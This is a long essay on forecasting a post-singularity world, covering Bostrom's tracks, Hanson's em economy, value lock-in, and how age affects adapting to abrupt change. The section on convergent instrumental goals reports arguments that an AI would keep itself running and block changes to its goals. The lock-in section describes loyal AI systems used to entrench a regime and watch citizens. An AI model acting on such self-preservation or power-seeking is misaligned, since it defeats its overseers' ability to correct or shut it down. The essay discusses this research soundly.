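Some people expect the world after a singularity to be alien in the sense of very unfamiliar, and perhaps unwelcome, but think they can already predict its general shape. They argue that physics and economics would still apply, and that anyone with a goal would still need the means to reach it. Similarly, an astronomer who knows the mass and radius of a planet nobody has visited can calculate how much a visitor would weigh there, but can't tell from those figures what the visitor would see.

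### Bostrom's tracks

In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Nick Bostrom gave expansion into space as an example of something predictable. He was fairly confident that a superintelligence would settle space in every direction at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, so the settled region would be a sphere. At half the speed of light, its radius would be 50 light years after one century and 100 after two. Doubling the radius would multiply the volume by eight. This forecast doesn't depend on the design of the spacecraft, but it does assume that the superintelligence wants more than it can find where it originated.

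Bostrom's other example was economic behaviour. If several independent superintelligences competed, one that could buy a part for less than it would cost to make would tend to buy it, and one that kept wasting its resources would fall behind the others. He suspected that there might be only one superintelligence, in which case economics would be much less useful for predicting its behaviour.

He then proposed a bolder method, which he called the track hypothesis. People will build the first superintelligence, so they should be able to influence its values, and it would have the technology to make the world fit them. A forecaster could therefore list the values that the most influential people are likely to hold at the time and work out which state of the world would best satisfy each one. The world would follow one of these tracks to the end. For example, if the builders cared only about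 pleasure, the superintelligence would gradually rearrange matter to produce as much pleasure as possible.

The track hypothesis lets forecasters predict the opinions of a few people in the near future instead of technology in the far future. That is easier, but it works only if the superintelligence ends up with its builders' values. Bostrom thought it would, unless they made a serious mistake. He found it hard to believe that a superintelligence would want to turn the universe into park benches, mainly because nobody would choose to build one that did. But people might build one by accident, and every possible accident adds a track that no survey of the builders' opinions would reveal. The builders may also disagree, and a compromise between a company's founders, its investors and a government may not resemble any of the futures on the forecaster's list.

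### Forecasts that don't require knowing the goal

Some forecasts might hold whatever a superintelligence valued. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to behave in certain ways, such as improving themselves, "unless explicitly counteracted". Researchers now speak of *convergent instrumental goals*, which are instrumental because an agent wants them as a means to something else, and convergent because they would help with a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) explains that a machine built to fetch coffee or make paperclips can't do its job if it has been shut down, so it has a reason to keep itself running. A machine that wants paperclips also has a reason to stop people changing what it wants, since the change would probably mean fewer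 paperclips. Resources and information help with almost any goal. Someone who didn't know what a superintelligence wanted could therefore still expect it to gather resources and protect itself.

Thorstad objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) that showing something would be useful to an agent doesn't show that the agent will pursue it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Tarsney finds some truth in the idea that agents seek power, but proves that it often can't be used to predict what they will do, because in many situations nobody can tell which option brings more power without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. For example, whether a boat or a well gives someone on an island more power depends on whether they want to leave or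 stay.

Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal. A superintelligence is the agent most likely to be in that position, so the forecast is more useful here than for ordinary AI systems. But Thorstad's objection still applies, because a superintelligence that cared enough about people might decline a chance to take over. A forecaster would have to know its values to predict that.

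Hal Finney's argument about insects supports a similarly modest forecast. He argued that insects cope with people without understanding them, and that ants can predict a little of what humans do. He thought people might likewise draw a few simple conclusions about posthumans, perhaps from general principles of evolution.

But ants evolved their habits over a very long time, and people would have to get their rules about superintelligence right much sooner. A simple rule can also fail badly when a more intelligent creature exploits it. Ant bait, for example, exploits the ants' usually good habit of carrying sweet food back to the nest.

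### A society of copied minds

The most detailed forecast of a world after ordinary humans is Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016). An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to behave as that person would. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap to make, then applies standard findings from physics, economics and other sciences to ask what their society would be like. He chooses the answer that seems most likely, and when several seem about equally likely, he tends to choose the one that is simplest to analyse. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation. All the answers have to fit together in one consistent scenario.

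Ems are easier to forecast than other artificial minds because they start out as copies of people, so a great deal of existing research on people would apply to them. Nobody has studied the psychology of a superintelligence designed from scratch. Anders Sandberg, in *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, describes the em scenario as a small gap in the mist that covers the future.

Some of Hanson's results depend on little more than physics. An em that runs a thousand times faster than a person reacts a thousand times faster. If a person takes a tenth of a second to react, the em takes a ten-thousandth, during which light travels 30 kilometres. For a signal to go there and back in that time, two such ems can be at most 15 kilometres apart, the figure Hanson gives for a comfortable meeting. Limits like this help explain why he expects most ems to live in a few very dense cities.

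His forecast about wages takes more steps. He told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job must fall to:

wage = H + T/N + P

Here H is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em, T is the cost of training an em for the job, and N is the number of trained copies. P is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for that type of job.

Suppose human lawyers earn £60,000 a year and an em's hardware costs £5,000 a year. Training an em in law costs £100,000, or £10,000 a year over a ten-year career.

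1. The first em lawyer charges £50,000. It undercuts every human lawyer and still has £35,000 left after paying for its hardware and training.
2. That surplus is a reason to make copies. If 10,000 copies share one training bill, training costs each of them only £1 a year.
3. An em copied from a different person learns the same job, and its copies charge £40,000. The first em's copies have to match that or lose the work. Both sides can keep cutting their prices while they make more copies.
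4. The cuts stop when the wage only just covers the costs. If P is £500 a year, the wage is £5,000 + £1 + £500, or £5,501.

Renting more hardware would end a shortage of em lawyers, whereas a shortage of human lawyers can last for years because each one takes more than twenty years to raise and train.

Hanson's estimate is looser than this example. He expects almost all wages to fall to within about a factor of four of the hardware cost by the time employers can choose among ems from 1,000 different people and 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds. With hardware at £5,000, that means a wage of up to about £20,000. In a passage from the book that the economist Bryan Caplan quotes on Econlib, Hanson gives two conditions: enough ems must be willing to copy themselves, and they must not organise to avoid competing. He adds that talent would earn little extra, because the most skilled em is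 as easy to copy as any other. Employers would therefore hire more lawyers and fewer janitors.

People who remained human could not live on such wages if food and housing cost more than an em's hardware. But Hanson expects the economy to double every few weeks, so their investments could grow enormously. This would again favour people old enough to have savings.

Hanson expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulated human brains ("ems") arrived. That now looks wrong, since AI systems already help to design their successors and nobody has emulated a human brain. His wage forecast may still hold. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI in general. If AI workers multiply much faster than physical capital such as railways, each extra worker has less to work with and adds less to output, so wages fall.

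### What competition would do to the minds

In Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander praised Hanson's book but doubted that ems would stay human enough for its method to work, because the competition that lowers their wages would also reward employers who altered their minds. Hanson himself suggests that ems might suppress their interest in sex. Alexander expected employers to go further and give ems something like permanent stimulants, since ems have no bodies to damage and a backup could replace any mind that broke. Employers might also control the parts of an em's mind that produce pleasure. Ems would then think only about the task in front of them, and research on ordinary people would reveal little about them.

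Alexander feared that this would eventually lead to an economy with no people in it. A company run by algorithms would make batteries for the lorries of other companies run by algorithms, and none of them would make anything for people.

Caplan made a similar objection with a simpler argument in a second post on Econlib (2016). He argued that employers would decide whom to copy, so they could choose the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. The outcome would then be roughly the opposite of what Hanson infers from typical humans.

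In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that human habits exist because they are useful. Workers who take breaks get more done, and people whose minds wander may notice problems they would miss while concentrating. Competition would therefore repair and reuse most of these habits instead of throwing them out, though he offered no assurances about the long term.

Hanson's reply is reasonable for the first ems, but ems would run so fast that the long term would arrive very soon. He expects their whole era to last only a year or two on a human calendar. His wage forecast is safer than most of the others because it depends on cheap copying and hardly at all on what ems are like. If employers chose ems that never objected to being copied, wages would fall sooner. His forecasts about friendship, love and swearing depend much more on parts of human nature that competition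 might remove.

Hanson puts the chance that his exact scenario will happen at much less than one in a thousand. He expects his analysis to be useful in at least 30 per cent of future situations if his assumptions hold, and in at least 10 per cent overall. Low odds for the full scenario are to be expected, because every detail has to be right. If a scenario contains ten independent details, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. Sandberg also warns in his review that extra details make a story more convincing even though they make it less likely. Hanson's outline therefore deserves more trust than his details.

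### How values could last

Bostrom's tracks lead somewhere definite only if nothing diverts the world from them, and in the past something nearly always has. The Nazi regime, which Hitler said would last a thousand years, lasted twelve. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove the usual causes of change. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, and lock-in as a point after which far fewer outcomes remain likely than before. They claim that people could build institutions that pursue fixed values for millions of years, but they say much less about whether anyone would.

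Such an institution would first need an exact record of its values. Writing is a poor record, since nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. With AGI, an institution could store a mind that understood what its founders wanted, and run it whenever a new question arose. Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant by the United States Constitution.

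Computers can also keep a record from decaying. Suppose each digit in each copy of a file has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, independently of the other copies. If the institution keeps three copies and goes with the majority, it gets a digit wrong only when at least two copies have that digit wrong. The chance of that is about three in a million. With five copies, it is about one in a hundred million. Keeping the copies on different continents protects them from fires and earthquakes.

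Governments also fall when soldiers and officials refuse orders or seize power themselves. Loyal AI systems could replace them. These systems might change as they learned, so a government could reset them often, have fresh copies supervise experienced ones, and test them in simulated crises. It could even assign one to watch each citizen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman estimate that renting roughly a human brain's worth of computing power cost about $10 an hour in 2022, or nearly $90,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen 6- to 300-fold every decade. At the slowest rate, the annual cost would be below $15,000 after ten years and about $2,400 after twenty.

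The last cause of change is that rulers grow old and die, and their successors want different things. AI systems need not age, and medicine might stop people from ageing too. But an analysis by Sandberg suggests that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing, so loyal enforcement would probably do more than long life to keep a regime in place.

The authors are more confident about storing values than about making AI systems that keep to them. They suggest that an institution could forbid a line of thought that kept changing a system's values, and in the extreme case could halt progress in philosophy altogether.

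### Where the ball lands

MacAskill prefers a broader idea, *persistent path-dependence*. An event has a persistent path-dependent effect if history could easily have gone another way, the effect lasts for a meaningful share of civilisation's lifetime, and it predictably makes the far future better or worse. The world can still change afterwards. For example, if a star system is much easier to defend than to attack, the first people to claim one could keep it indefinitely. Their heirs might trade it or change their minds about how to use it, but what happened later would still depend on who was quickest or richest when the claims were made.

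Critics object that civilisation has always been in flux, so the effects of anything people do now will fade. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, yet it always settles in a slot. The causes of flux could also run out. For example, once people had discovered nearly everything there was to discover, new inventions would stop disrupting society.

Lock-in would make the far future much easier to predict for people who lived after it, but people today might know only that things will eventually settle, not how. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely the possible futures differ in how good they are, to fall by about a third this century. Most of the variance would then remain at the century's end.

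Lock-in would also affect the generations differently. The young have always outlived the old and taken over from them. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances largely as older scientists die, and MacAskill wonders whether moral progress works the same way. If the people in power at the time of the transition stopped ageing, or could choose the values of everyone born later, the young might never take over. Because rulers are usually much older than seventeen, a world that preserved their values would probably be more unwelcome to a seventeen-year-old than to people of the rulers' own age.

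### Whether competition or drift would undo it

Holden Karnofsky used lock-in to argue that this could be the most important century, but later listed lock-in among the weakest parts of his case in *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes. One reason to doubt lock-in is that small risks add up. Caplan made this point about Hanson's hope that ems would respect human property. Suppose that each generation of ems has a 0.5 per cent chance of seizing it. If 100 generations pass in one human year, the chance of a seizure within that year is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39 per cent. The same problem affects any arrangement that faces a constant risk in each generation, and faster change tends to make it fail sooner.

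MacAskill thinks that the risk could keep shrinking. Rulers who were secure for ten years could use that time to secure the next twenty, and then the forty after that, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Seventeen such periods add up to more than 1.3 million years. If the rulers had a 95 per cent chance of surviving each period, they would have about a 42 per cent chance of surviving them all. If they faced a 5 per cent risk every ten years, their chance of lasting a single millennium would be about 0.6 per cent. Their long-term survival therefore depends mostly on whether each secure period lets them secure a longer one. MacAskill suggests that the American founders may have managed something like this, but their constitution is only in its fifth period.

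Competition also threatens lock-in, because a society that bans philosophy or new technology to protect its values may fall behind one that doesn't. If two equally rich rivals grow at 2 and 3 per cent a year, the faster one will be about seven times richer after two centuries. Global lock-in therefore needs either a power with no serious rivals or conditions in which defence is much easier than attack. Castles and trenches gave defenders only a temporary advantage, and MacAskill's best candidate for a permanent one is the distance between stars.

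If competition continued, however, Hanson's kind of forecast would work better, because competitors who ignored costs would lose. Bostrom's kind would work better if one power ended competition, because that power could shape the world to suit its values. The world would be hardest to predict if nobody was in charge but competition was too weak to eliminate those who made mistakes, because values could then drift almost anywhere. Hanson has recently worried that human culture is already in this condition.

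### Knowing the goal but not the place

Bostrom acknowledged that even someone who knew which track the world was on might know little about where it led. If everyone knew that the later world would contain as much pleasure as possible, it might still be very hard to work out what arrangement of matter would achieve that, and whether it would include bodies, houses or weather. People today also couldn't imagine what such intense pleasure would feel like. Bostrom allowed that posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us in this respect as we are to goldfish, but he thought we could still usefully predict much of what they did.

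An outline of this kind would help with some decisions. A family convinced by the argument about wages might put its savings into shares instead of law school. But the outline would hardly help anyone live in the later world, just as knowing that a city's government wants everyone to be happy doesn't help a visitor find the right bus. A grandmother and her grandson could both learn the outline in an afternoon and still have nearly everything else to learn when they arrived.

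## Whether age changes how people meet an abrupt change

A grandmother and grandson might both have nearly everything to learn after a singularity, but they might not learn it at the same speed. If he adapts in three years and she needs thirty, the new world is much less alien to him, even if they were equally lost at first. Youth might make it easier to pick up new skills, which would make the world less unfamiliar, and to grow fond of new ways of living, which would make it less unwelcome.

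### A teenager who felt at home

In his 1997 email about growing up with computers, Yudkowsky argued that the singularity would be less of a shock to people his age. He was so used to computers that he had once dragged his finger across a printed paragraph to select it. Someone raised in the physical world expects its laws to stay fixed and everything else to change over decades. Inside a computer, he wrote, the laws change too, and the only constant is Moore's Law, which he took to mean that things always get faster, more powerful and more complex. A world remade by machines was therefore "homey and familiar" to him.

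Yudkowsky guessed that the brain might have a "maturation window", an early period in which it settles what counts as a person. A baby treats a wind-up car as an animal because it moves by itself. A child who meets a computer early enough might likewise come to see computers as people, while an adult could learn to use one but would never quite feel that way about it. His only evidence was his own case.

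Dan Clemmensen, who was 47, replied that the theory might need some modification. He had encountered his first computer at 20, yet he thought the singularity inevitable and was optimistic about it. He credited science fiction, which had kept his mind on the future since he was about nine. Yudkowsky answered that anyone can get comfortable with an idea, but that people differ in their instinctive reaction and in how long they take to get past it. He also wondered whether the next generation would have a vision of the future that made the singularity look as quaint as domes and ray guns. That possibility frightened him because he had no idea what such a vision could be.

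Damien Sullivan, whom Yudkowsky had addressed as a member of the older generation, pointed out that he was 22. He was willing to move his mind onto a computer, but he feared the singularity because it might wipe people out, and growing up with a Macintosh doesn't reduce that risk. Yudkowsky was comfortable with the singularity at the time, but he later became one of the best-known people warning that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone.

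The exchange suggests that early experience affects what seems strange, but that interest can make up for a late start. A message from the following February, *Re: Singularity or Holocaust*, predicted that the generation gap would shrink until the only divide was between people who kept pace and people who didn't. The writer's example was a co-worker with an outdated computer and a very slow modem. If that is right, the divide could separate people of the same age.

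### A head start that never wears off

Age could also matter because of what people own. If superhuman AI leads to a cure for ageing, new generations will join older ones instead of replacing them. People who hold money and senior posts when the cure arrives need never retire or pass on their wealth. Death, taxes and careless heirs now break up most fortunes eventually, but with a cure the person who made the fortune could go on managing it.

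Suppose that AI matches people at nearly everything within 15 years, and that a cure reaches the public 20 years after that. Someone who is 45 today would be 80 by then, with a fair chance of still being alive. Most people who are 70 today would have died. Today's middle-aged would be the winners, because they are old enough to have savings and could live long enough to keep them.

A head start in wealth behaves differently from one in skills. Suppose two people each save £5,000 a year, and one began 40 years before the other. Without interest, the earlier saver has only 4 per cent more once the later one has been saving for a thousand years. With interest at 3 per cent, the earlier saver still has more than three times as much, because 1.03⁴⁰ is about 3.3 and both fortunes keep growing at the same rate. In the rough calculation of distance, a large enough change made the gap between old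 and young negligible, but time alone would not do the same for a gap in wealth.

Being born in 1981 instead of 2009 would matter less each year if the economy grew much faster than old fortunes did and people without savings got a share of the growth. It would matter more if the growth went mainly to people who already owned stock.

### Germany after 1990

A good test of whether age matters would be a change in the rules that affected people of every age on the same day. German reunification came close to this in October 1990, when East Germany adopted the West's political and economic system. In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used a large household survey from 1997 and 2002 to study how 45 years of communism had affected people's opinions. Respondents said whether the state or private bodies should provide financial security for the unemployed, the sick,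 families, the old and people who need care.

West Germans were the comparison group. The two regions had almost identical average incomes before the war, and the Allies drew the border for reasons unrelated to people's views on state support. After adjusting for income, education, occupation and other differences, the economists found that in 1997 East Germans were between 14.5 and 17 percentage points more likely than West Germans to want the state to provide.

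The gap between East and West Germans was much wider among the old. On security in old age, East Germans born in 1930 or earlier were 49 points more likely than West Germans of the same age to favour the state, compared with 3 points for those born after 1975. On unemployment, the gap was 21 points for the oldest group and 11 for the youngest.

The oldest East Germans had lived under communism for longer than the youngest, so comparing them can't show whether age itself makes people adapt badly. People born in 1925 and 1940 make a better comparison, because both groups had spent the same 45 years in the East, but the first was 15 years older when the system ended. If age alone were responsible, the older group should be more attached to the state. On some questions, however, support was highest among people born between 1931 and 1945. The very oldest could remember life before communism,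 which may have weakened its influence on them.

The difference in views between East and West Germans shrank between 1997 and 2002. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that about two-thirds of this came from adults changing their views and a third from younger people replacing older ones. They calculated that, if the pace held, the difference would disappear between 20 and 40 years after reunification.

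Convergence later slowed. When the survey repeated its questions in 2017, East Germans were still almost 10 points more likely than West Germans to say that the state should support the sick, and that gap had shrunk by only 1.5 points in 15 years. On average, East Germans who answered all three times had not moved statistically significantly closer to West Germans since 2002. Most of the remaining convergence came from older people dying and younger people reaching adulthood. People born in the 1990s to East German parents had never lived under communism, but they were still more likely than other Germans their age to favour state support for families.

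These answers measure what people want, so they are much better evidence of whether people find a new world unwelcome than of whether they find it unfamiliar. A pensioner in Leipzig can believe that the state should pay for everyone's care and still be at ease with a western bank account.

### Arriving in Vancouver

Researchers can separate age from length of experience by studying immigrants, because people of different ages arrive in different years. Earlier studies had interviewed immigrants who were all about the same age, so those who had arrived youngest had also been there longest. Cheung, Chudek and Heine, in *Evidence for a Sensitive Period for Acculturation*, avoided this problem by questioning 232 people aged 18 to 60 who had moved from Hong Kong to Vancouver at ages from 1 to 50. The questionnaire measured how strongly they identified with Canadian culture, for example by asking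 whether they enjoyed typical North American jokes.

People who had spent more years in Canada identified with it more if they arrived before the age of about 14 and a half, but extra years made no clear difference among later arrivals. The estimated effect of each extra year fell steadily with age at arrival and reached zero at about 25. By that estimate, a child who arrived at five came to identify with Canada about twice as fast as one who arrived at fifteen.

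If there is a window and it closes at 14 or 15, the study supports the claim that old and young would be in the same position after a singularity. A seventeen-year-old and a seventy-year-old would both be too late, and only children below that age would have an advantage. Yudkowsky's maturation window would have a similar result, because nobody alive before the transition could have met a superintelligence in infancy.

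In a later online survey, the same researchers studied a larger group of 569 immigrants to the United States (Chudek, Cheung and Heine, 2015). People who had arrived younger had again adopted more of the new culture, as had people who had stayed longer, but the researchers found no similar cut-off in the early teens. A gradual decline is worse for the claim than a cut-off, because it would leave the seventeen-year-old with much of the child's advantage.

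Cheung and colleagues also noted that children and their parents live differently in a new country. Children go to primary school and join teams, while their parents may work among people from home. Some of what looks like the flexibility of a young brain may therefore come from spending every school day with Canadian classmates. A seventy-year-old with the same daily contact might learn more than we expect, though probably more slowly than the children.

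### Whether adults change their minds for good

Germany and Vancouver are unusual cases. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) studied ordinary American adults, using 183 measures of attitudes and behaviour from surveys that questioned the same people three times over four years. It examined whether people who gave a new answer had really changed or would soon return to their old one.

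Their method compares how well the first two answers predict the third:

predicted third answer = a + b × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here *a* is a constant and *b* measures how predictable people are overall. The important number, φ, is close to 1 if changes last, because the second answer then makes the first out of date. It is 0.5 if people only fluctuate around a settled view, because both answers are then equally good clues to that view.

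For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. One question asked whether a woman pregnant through rape should be able to have a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first and second surveys. If all these changes had been temporary, about half of the 257, or 129 people, should have given the new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, are the evidence of lasting change. About 40 per cent of the 183 questions gave no evidence of lasting change.

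A clear difference by age appeared on only 22 items. Young people changed more on 14 of them, and some of these, including general political outlook and whether most people can be trusted, showed no evidence of lasting change after age 30. Older people changed more on the other eight, including whether elderly parents should live with their children, perhaps because few young adults have had to think about where their parents will live. A different statistical method, applied to more than 500 questions from the same survey, gave even stronger evidence that people settle their views before adulthood.

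If most people have fixed their outlook by 18, a seventeen-year-old has only slightly more room to change than a grandparent. But one of them may already have an outlook closer to the new world. Similarly, if two people are equally stubborn about food, the one who already likes chillies will have an easier time in Mexico.

Settled views can also change when something important happens. Between 2006 and 2014, when American politicians of both parties were changing their position on gay marriage, answers to all six questions about gay rights showed evidence of lasting change, and not only among the young. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer surveys that people's attitudes and values also shift after major events in their own lives. A singularity would be a bigger event than a wedding or the birth of a first child, so the stability of people's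 opinions in quieter years is a poor guide to how they would respond to it.

Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge that if every American had moved two steps in the same direction between surveys, their model would have absorbed the shift into the constant *a*, and φ would not have reflected it. This limit matters even more here, because the method is good at detecting people whose views change relative to one another but would miss almost all of a transition that changed everybody's mind at once.

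### Hiring in the age of AI

So far, AI itself seems to be harder on the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed the payrolls of American firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people. They divided occupations into five groups by how much of the work AI could do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. A year earlier, the shortfall had been 15 per cent. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

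Firms hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them, and the decline was concentrated in jobs where people use AI to do a task for them instead of to help them do it. The economists suggest that AI is better at replacing knowledge that can be written down, which is most of what a new graduate has, than knowledge people pick up over years of practice. Accountants, for example, learn from experience which clients tend to forget to mention a second property.

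They do not claim that AI caused the decline. Exposed and less exposed jobs were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. In one comparison, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of workers with degrees in each occupation reduced the gap to about 9 points. Adjusting further for interest rates and working from home reduced it to 8 points, which was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Education might be the real explanation, or AI might be reducing employment through its effect on graduates, who hold many of the jobs it can do.

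The decline was also steeper in these payrolls than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite other researchers who disagree about what is happening. Tucker found a similar pattern by age in government records, with fewer people entering junior jobs. Rodgers and Kassens describe a labour market with little hiring or firing, which would hurt anyone looking for a first job even without AI. Hyman and colleagues found some signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, so older workers may not be safe for long.

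None of this means that young people are worse at adapting. A 23-year-old may use AI better than anyone at a company and still not get a job there because it has no openings. Experienced workers have so far had the advantage of already being employed, and one who had to look for a new job at 50 might have the same difficulty. Their other advantage, knowledge that nobody has written down, would last only until AI systems acquired it too. Superintelligent systems presumably would, and old and young workers would then be more alike, because neither would have much to offer employers.

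### Nobody to copy

In all these cases people had an existing society to adapt to. East Germans joined a country with working courts, banks and political parties, and about 60 million people who knew how to use them. Immigrants to Vancouver could watch their neighbours. A new graduate who gets a job can ask colleagues. The German and Vancouver cases mainly show how quickly newcomers come to resemble the people already there, and after a fast singularity there would be no such people.

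After a singularity, nobody would have grown up in the new world, which could help either the young or the old. Much of the advantage of youth may come from joining in, at school or with friends who grew up in the place, and children would have no such classes or friends to join. On the other hand, people with nobody to copy have to experiment, and the young may be more willing to look foolish while they do. Machines might also take over the teaching. A patient tutor available at any hour would be especially useful to pensioners whom no school would admit, though it might mostly teach people to live in whatever way suited the machines.

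The later world might also keep changing. West German opinion moved towards the state between 1997 and 2017, but slowly enough that East Germans were adapting to a fairly steady target. Suppose a young person can absorb 20 units of change a year and an old person 10. If the world changes by 5 units a year, both keep up. If it changes by 15, the young person keeps up and the old one falls 5 further behind every year. If it changes by 1,000, they fall behind by 980 and 990 a year, which is almost the same. Age therefore matters most at middling speeds, when change is too fast for the old but not for the young. Germany in 1990 may have been such a case, and a singularity that took thirty years might be another.

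### Young brains with old habits

A cure for ageing might remove only part of the effect of age. If it restored the brain, it would presumably give a seventy-year-old back the quickness of a twenty-year-old, but it would not remove fifty years of habits or the reasons for keeping them. A surgeon who has spent decades mastering an operation gives up more by starting again than a student does, and may put it off for longer, however young her brain is. We also don't know whether people grow rigid only because their brain cells age, or partly because they learn more and more ways of doing things that have worked before. If experience is part of the cause, people who lived for centuries would get more set in their ways, and a cure for ageing would widen the difference between generations.

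A treatment that changed the mind more deeply, by reopening the window that Cheung and colleagues thought they had found, might let a pensioner take to a new culture as a five-year-old does. Cheung and colleagues suggest that such windows close because an animal that keeps learning new behaviour never gets the full benefit of what it has already mastered. People might worry that becoming so impressionable would make them lose their old loyalties. The Vancouver study found that immigrants who had arrived as small children identified with Chinese culture as much as those who had arrived as adults, which is mildly reassuring. But Vancouver has a large Chinese community to keep that culture going, and after a singularity there might be no similar community for the culture of 2026.

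Sandberg recalled a fellow lecturer saying that the people who could adapt to almost unlimited change would be the computer generation, "or perhaps their children who will scare their parents." If parents could alter their own minds as easily as their children could, they might have less reason to be scared. The old might have more money to pay for such changes and more to gain from them, but they might also be more reluctant to become someone else.

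If ageing were cured, the difference in age between any two people would eventually become trivial. Two people who are 17 and 70 today would be 10,017 and 10,070 after ten thousand years, and after a billion years hardly anything about them would depend on who was born first. But a cure would be slow to arrive even with superhuman help, because researchers would have to see whether treated animals grew old before giving it to everyone, and mice live for a few years and monkeys for decades. Unless AI could do without such trials, people would live through a fast transition years before the cure arrived, while some were still young and others old.

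## What forecasting is worth if the future is this strange

To prepare for an abrupt change, people need some idea of what is coming. They may not be able to get one if the later world is alien in the sense of unpredictable. In his 1998 comment on Vinge, Bostrom pointed out that if we could know nothing about the world after a singularity, we would have no reason to try to make it turn out well, because we could not tell how anything we do now would affect it.

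Bostrom's point counts against anyone who says both that the future is unknowable and that we must take great care over the first superintelligence. Vinge came close to saying both. He called the later world unknowable, yet he told Hanson that speculating about superhumans might be a matter of life and death. Bostrom's point doesn't prove that the later world is predictable, since the claim that it is unknowable could have unwelcome consequences and still be true.

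Partial ignorance causes trouble too. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. In the *simple* kind, the unknown effects balance out. Holding a door for a stranger might delay them by a few seconds, so that they conceive a different child, whose descendants might include a tyrant. But the child they would otherwise have conceived is just as likely to have a tyrant among its descendants, so this possibility is no reason to stop holding doors. In the *complex* kind, there are real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no clear way to weigh them. A charity that hands out mosquito nets saves children's lives, but it also changes the size of later populations, and people disagree about whether that is good or bad in the long run.

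Preparing for a singularity involves complex cluelessness. Money for safety research might make AI systems safer, or it might make companies confident enough to release dangerous ones sooner. Each prediction has some support, so a donor can't assume they cancel out.

### What a better guess is worth

A forecast is useful to someone only if it leads them to choose better than they would have without it. Suppose a seventeen-year-old thinks two futures are equally likely. In one, human lawyers still earn good money. In the other, AI does nearly all legal work and the gains go to shareholders. Law school is worth 10 in the first future and 0 in the second, and the reverse is true of putting the tuition money into shares. Without a forecast, either plan is worth 5 on average.

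Now suppose she can consult a forecast that is right with probability *q*. If she follows it, she gets 10 whenever it is right, so she averages 10*q*. When *q* is 0.6, she averages 6, which is 1 more than she would average by tossing a coin. When *q* is 0.5, the forecast adds nothing.

She may also have a third plan, which is to go into nursing. Suppose that patients still want human nurses in both futures, and that nursing is worth 7 in each.

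| Chance that the forecast is right (*q*) | Average from following it | Gain with law school and shares only | Gain when nursing is also possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

Once nursing is an option, the forecast is worthless unless *q* exceeds 0.7. So people who distrust long-range forecasts only have to find a plan that does fairly well either way, rather than show that the forecasts are no better than a coin toss.

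People who care about the far future often reply that a slight edge is valuable when the stakes are enormous. If 10 stands for £10 million, raising *q* from 0.5 to 0.51 is worth £100,000. This reasoning is correct when the only choices are gambles. But if the safe plan's payoff grows in proportion, the safe plan is still the better choice, however large the sums.

Complex cluelessness makes the calculation harder, because perhaps nobody knows what *q* is. If she can say only that *q* lies between 0.4 and 0.6, following the forecast is worth between 4 and 6, and she can't tell whether that beats a coin toss. She might also be wrong about which plan suits which future. For example, AI could create so many new disputes that lawyers prosper.

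A forecast is most useful to people who still have large choices to make. A seventy-year-old with a pension might learn as much from it as a young person would, but have nothing to change except where he keeps his savings. Long-range forecasts therefore give the young an advantage in preparing for a singularity, but only if the forecasts are any good.

### Forecasts that came due

The obvious way to estimate *q* is to check old forecasts. Muehlhauser (2019) tried this for Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, but found it hard to learn much of value from past forecasts of ten years or more.

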